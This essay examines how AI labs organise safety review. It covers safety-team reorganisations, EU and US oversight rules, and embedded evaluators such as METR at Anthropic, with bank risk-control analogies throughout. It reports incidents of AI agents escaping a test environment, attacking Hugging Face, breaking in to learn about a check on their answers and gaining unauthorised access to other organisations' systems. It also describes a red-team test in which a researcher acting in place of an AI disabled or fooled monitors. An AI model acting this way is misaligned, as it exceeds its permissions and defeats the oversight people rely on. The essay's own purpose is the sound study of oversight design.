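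Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut the team to about seven, mostly through transfers, and that Microsoft then dismissed the rest during wider layoffs. A Microsoft vice-president had told the team that the company was putting more of this work into individual product teams, and that top management was pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

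Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, and said it had increased its spending on responsible AI. Former team members said that product staff did not know how to apply the office's principles and that the team's job had been to show them. The team had also warned that an image generator could harm artists' livelihoods. Its members told Platformer that Microsoft had tested the product with the public without first adopting their suggested remedies. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response.

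Meta confirmed to Reuters in November 2023 that it was breaking up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the unit that runs AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company. Press reports at the time said the old team had little independence and had to negotiate at length before anyone adopted its ideas. If so, the staff may have lost little authority in the move, which put them where engineers made the choices.

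In May 2025, National Public Radio reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. Like a bank's approval rules for new products, the plan works only if product teams recognise risky changes and describe them fully.

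In January 2024, *Wired* reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked new products against the company's AI principles, and that members had moved to Trust and Safety, which combats abuse of Google's services. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that responsible AI researchers would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility staff would join Trust and Safety, where Google was investing in more testing. Pichai's plan put people who improve models beside the builders and people who test them in a central unit, much as Saxon Bank and JP Morgan Private Bank used two risk groups.

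None of the three companies has published how often its reviewers changed or delayed products before and after these moves. The moves also coincided with layoffs, new products and intense competition, so the companies' later mistakes are not enough to show whether moving staff closer helped or did harm.

### OpenAI's team closures

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, puts the actual share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as saying that "safety culture and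 processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Lawfare quotes him describing a team "struggling for compute".

A team with its own name and leaders could still lack resources, because the company's management allocated computing power. NASA's shuttle safety staff had the same weakness. But Superalignment was a team of safety researchers, so its closure reduced work on long-term methods and only indirectly affected who judged whether a model was safe to release.

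By August 2024, eight more researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to a second report by Fortune (2024). *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, whose team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready for such systems, resigned in October. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, and the company moved his team's members to other groups. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its small Mission Alignment team and moved the staff elsewhere. That team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews models.

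The changes of summer 2026 did affect reviewers. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Wired* report that chief research officer Mark Chen had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving. His work had included the tests for dangerous abilities that the Safety Advisory Group relies on.

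In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The team reportedly closed at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The newspaper described the change as streamlining before a public share offering. OpenAI denied the report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

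Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree over whether that amounts to closing the team. Constantin's main criticism is that no single team now assesses all the risks together. A bank that leaves risk control to each business has the same difficulty adding up its exposures. For example, the cybersecurity leader might find that a model can break into poorly protected computers, while the self-improvement leader finds that it can run its own experiments for a week. Each result may fall below its own threshold, but a model that could do both could use stolen computers to run more experiments. Someone has to compare the two results, and Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could do so, but they would depend on what the separate leaders reported to them.

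Closer integration may also help, because safety staff who report to a research leader are likely to hear about a new training method while it is still easy to change. But one executive now has to weigh a research deadline against a safety objection before the dispute reaches anyone else.

### After the 2026 reorganisation

In early August, within weeks of the merger, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work and slowed the model down. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step, and says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened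 its protections. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the following Astra model at the end of the month because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

These decisions suggest that someone could still slow a release after the merger, but they do not show that reviewers under a research leader judge as strictly as before. Astra came out about four weeks after the pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group thought the new protections sufficient or whether a separate unit would have asked for more time. The delays also concerned dangers that were obvious from the company's own tests. A reviewer who had become too sympathetic would be more likely to give way on a doubtful result, and the public would not see that happen.

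David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). No AI lab has an equivalent of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

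OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the company's explanation that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three published a letter to the company's leaders and said their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. The facts remain in dispute, but either way the company can dismiss someone whose warnings involve confidential material, as most warnings about an unreleased model do.

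### What Europe's code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
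- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

The last three parts correspond closely to a bank's three lines, and the rule on support and monitoring follows the same principle as the European Banking Authority's guidelines. A company can meet the requirement by adopting this division, or it can try to show that another arrangement works as well.

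OpenAI's new structure fits this division awkwardly. An executive who leads both research and safety cannot be the independent monitor in the code's model, and neither can a chief science officer at Anthropic. Either company may have given the monitoring role to someone else. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain its compliance. The framework gives oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland but does not name an executive for monitoring. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, so the Irish board supervises risks from models that the American company's chief executive releases.

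The code governs executives' responsibilities and lets companies place more junior staff where they choose. A company could put a safety reviewer on a training team and still comply, provided the reviewer's chain of command leads to an independent executive.

### The December deadline for auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing that deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives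 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had staff who monitored their models, so the first requirement may change little for them. An ongoing outside auditor is a larger step, because labs have mostly chosen when to invite outside testers and what to show them. Under its framework, for example, OpenAI promises independent tests only where it thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible.

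The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them, and an AI company that dislikes a report could look for another firm the following year. The auditors will also need the right access. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an auditor who can only question a finished model may miss an aim that one with the training data would find. A company could meet the December deadline with a contract that gives either kind of access.

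## Where an AI lab's safety reviewers could sit

Neither the European code nor the White House accord specifies where an individual safety reviewer should work. Researchers, evaluators and lab leaders have made more specific proposals since 2022, which differ mainly over whether a reviewer must be present during a model's development.

### The three lines in an AI company

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies the banks' three lines to a lab's own staff. The leaders of research projects and AI products would form the first line. They would manage the risks of their own work under one executive, such as the chief scientific officer, because sharing that responsibility among several executives can weaken it. The risk, legal and compliance teams would form the second line, with a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.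 Internal auditors would be the third line.

Large technology companies already had risk and audit teams when Schuett wrote, but these mostly dealt with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, so he proposed expanding their role. Smaller labs usually had neither team and would have to appoint someone.

Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to a lab's technical safety researchers, who rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He counts some of the measures they develop, such as training a model further on carefully chosen data, among the first line's tools. This suggests placing safety researchers and safety reviewers separately. A researcher who builds a filter against questions about biological weapons works best beside the engineers who will use it, and it does no harm if the researcher wants them to succeed. The reviewer who decides whether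 the filter is good enough should be a different person and answer to somebody else, because a person who did both jobs might have to report that three months of their own work fails on one dangerous question in fifty.

There is little evidence for the plan. Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk, although 88% of the chief auditors who answered a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations used them. He also cites the criticism that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The same criticism applies to any reviewer who works at a distance.

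Internal auditors matter because a board gets most of its information from executives and needs an ally inside the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers can capture these auditors, and that the auditors help only if they can recognise bad practices. A lab could employ auditors itself or hire an outside firm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares the two options by how well each protects the lab's secrets and the auditors' independence.

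Schuett thinks that outside auditors may also lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that they usually see a company at a single moment. In 2026 some evaluators and labs tried to remove these handicaps by having the outsiders work inside the labs.

### Outsiders with a desk inside

Apollo Research, which tests AI models, is among those who argue for placing evaluators inside the lab. Outside evaluators have often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when staff are already using the model inside the company. For example, a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures,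 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone will not reveal these risks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face that began well before any final test. Apollo stands to gain if labs accept its argument, because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But reviewers can be brought in too late, as UBS's risk controllers were when the desk asked them to approve hedges for securities it already held.

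AI companies have argued along similar lines when merging their own safety staff with research teams. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to outside evaluators, promising them ongoing access like an employee's so that they could examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. By mid-October six staff of METR, the evaluation group that had reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports, had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

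Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. Anthropic therefore shows this material to evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company and who publish their conclusions. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

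In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot opt out of legal supervision. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff.

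The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is hard to answer. METR can publish a conclusion but cannot stop a training run, and an evaluator who fears losing access may soften a sentence without noticing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that working relationships with the companies affected the design of the process and some redaction decisions. Staff numbers seem to matter less, at least for a narrow question, since a few METR people reached conclusions in 2026 that differed from what Anthropic had told the public.

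### What METR learned from unpublished material

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so they had less access than the team that later worked inside the company. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

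The withheld examples therefore changed the reviewers' view of the safeguards more than their overall verdict. This matters for the next model, because weak monitoring does little harm when a model is harmless for lack of ability, but the monitoring has to work once the model is more capable. A reader of the public report might have expected the monitoring to work. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

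The second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August, the company said publicly that the work was going significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

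According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

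Much of this correction was already in the private report, so a reviewer who had read that report could have made part of it without being embedded. The eleven weeks produced an independent but uncertain estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the withheld evidence as open to several interpretations, which left Anthropic's own researchers unsure too. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have little evidence with which to check METR's conclusion.

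Outside reviewers can also find errors by reading carefully. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

### Which bank lessons apply

Three conditions make it more valuable for reviewers to sit close to the work in an AI lab than in most banks. First, few people can judge questions such as whether a better safety score comes from a safer model or an easier test. Second, a trading system records every position, but the reason someone changed a training reward may exist only in a conversation. Third, the work moves quickly. Kaplan and Mikes advised organisations to review risks about as often as those risks change. If a lab now makes two years' progress in one, a yearly review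 covers as much change as a review every two years did before.

Scarce expertise is another reason not to embed every reviewer. If a lab has only ten people who can judge a dangerous result and places all ten in development teams, nobody outside those teams could tell whether one of the ten had lost their independence from their team.

Other conditions favour separation. Reviewers and developers often have the same training and friends, and they may hold shares in the same company. They may also agree that the world is safer if their own lab stays ahead, which makes delay look dangerous. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, notes that the August report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Developers want to avoid a catastrophe, much as the pilots in Power and colleagues' study wanted a safe flight. But a catastrophe would mostly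 harm people outside the company, while the gains from a launch go to its shareholders and staff.

A bank also has more checks than an AI lab. If a risk manager on a trading desk starts siding with the traders, the bank's auditors or regulator may still notice. An AI lab has few outside inspectors, so embedding safety reviewers in the teams they review is riskier there.

A lab can also set fixed limits, which most of UBS's businesses lacked. It could forbid staff to use a new model until monitoring covers it, or cap how long an agent may run without a person checking its work. The Credit Suisse case is a reason to decide in advance who enforces these limits.

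### One model from plan to release

A lab training a model to work alone on long programming tasks could use embedded, separate or rotating safety reviewers. An embedded reviewer belongs to the training team and reports to its head. A separate reviewer belongs to a risk unit under an independent executive, reads formal reports and can refuse approval. A rotating reviewer also belongs to the risk unit but works beside the training team for one model, then moves to another team. The table shows what each reviewer would probably know and could stop.

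| Stage | Embedded reviewer | Separate reviewer | Rotating reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Hears the idea in an early meeting; can suggest changes, but the team's head decides | Reads the plan when the team applies for computing power; can refuse it | Hears the idea early; can ask the risk unit to refuse |
| Training | Notices a mistake within days; can ask for a pause | Learns of it from an incident report, if anyone writes one; can demand a restart | Notices it within days after learning the system; can order a one-day pause |
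| Testing | Knows which tests resemble the training material; can ask for harder ones | Keeps questions that the developers have never seen; can reject the results | Knows the model's history and brings tests from the last team; can ask the risk unit to reject the results |
| Internal use | Sees the shortcuts colleagues take; can object to them | Sees the usage records it has a right to; can withdraw access | Sees the shortcuts and the records; can ask the risk unit to withdraw access |
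| Release | Knows the weaknesses best; risks a bad appraisal by objecting | Knows what the final reports contain; can refuse approval | Knows most of the weaknesses; objects without risking a bad appraisal from the team, and leaves notes for a successor |

Changing a project at the planning stage takes almost no work, so even a reviewer with no formal power may be able to get it changed. Embedded and rotating reviewers have the advantage at this stage because they hear an idea before anyone has defended it in writing.

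Suppose the training run lasts 60 days and costs $2 million a day. On day 3 an error lets the grading software score the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model may then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. thezvi's list of lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August includes exposing models' reasoning to grading in this way, and training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

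In the imagined lab, the embedded reviewer notices the error on day 5, when restarting would waste $10 million, while the separate reviewer learns of it on day 50, when restarting would waste $100 million. If both can convince the lab's executives that the error will cause $40 million of harm, the executives restart on day 5 but carry on after day 50. However, the embedded reviewer has a boss with a deadline and may decide not to mention the error. The rotating reviewer is therefore given the power to order a one-day pause, which costs $2 million and gives the risk unit time to decide whether a restart is worth the further cost.

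Separation is most useful in testing, because developers should not see the questions. Google applied this rule to Gemini 2.5. A separate reviewer can keep the questions hidden, but needs someone who knows the training run to explain odd results, such as a high score that the model got only because it recognised the test.

Once staff begin using the model, a reviewer needs to know whether the monitoring works. To test this, METR (2026) had a researcher work inside Anthropic for weeks, acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. The test required access to internal systems, but the researcher did not have to belong to the team that built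 the monitors. A lab can also require approval before its own staff use a model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review at that point. In the imagined lab, the separate reviewer's refusal would matter more then than at release, when staff may have been using the model for months.

At release, a reviewer can still protect the public from misuse. An embedded reviewer knows which weaknesses the team has stopped discussing, while a separate reviewer is freest to object but may not know about them. A rotating reviewer's notes help if the lab requires the reviewer to record doubts as they arise, because notes written in the last week of the rotation will probably leave out whatever has come to seem normal.

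### When AI does much of the research

These comparisons assume that people make most of the decisions in developing a model. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

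A risk manager on a trading floor learns from what traders say before they act. An AI agent's work, by contrast, usually leaves a written record, as do the instructions people give it. As agents take over more of the work, more of what once went unwritten ends up in files. A reviewer with access to those files may learn more than one who sits with the engineers, who may not have read them.

In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for example, three outside investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI and spent six days on its premises with about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that they found the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Knowing OpenAI's staff for years would have been a poor substitute for the transcripts.

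An AI lab's records can be so large that they are hard to search. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, an outside organisation, and they contained a fourth incident. The prospect of an outside reader may have improved the work before METR read anything, as with audit partners whose successors will read their files.

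Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious. People reading them at five minutes each would have needed about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work for one person. Random sampling would not have been enough either. If a reviewer had read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or 9,200 incidents.

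Reviewers therefore have to rely on AI to read the records and on knowing where to look. If they use the lab's own model, a weakness in that model could affect both the agent's work and the check on it, much as an error in a trader's formula carries over when a risk manager uses it to value the trader's position. The same doubt applies to Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic included in its August report. An outside reviewer could run a second search with another company's model and compare the results.

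Reviewers still have to learn some things about the records from people. thezvi's list also includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. No search of the monitoring system would have found their work, but an engineer who knew about them could have mentioned it to a reviewer nearby. So even a reviewer who works mainly from records needs regular time with the development team, above all to ask which agents aren't being recorded.
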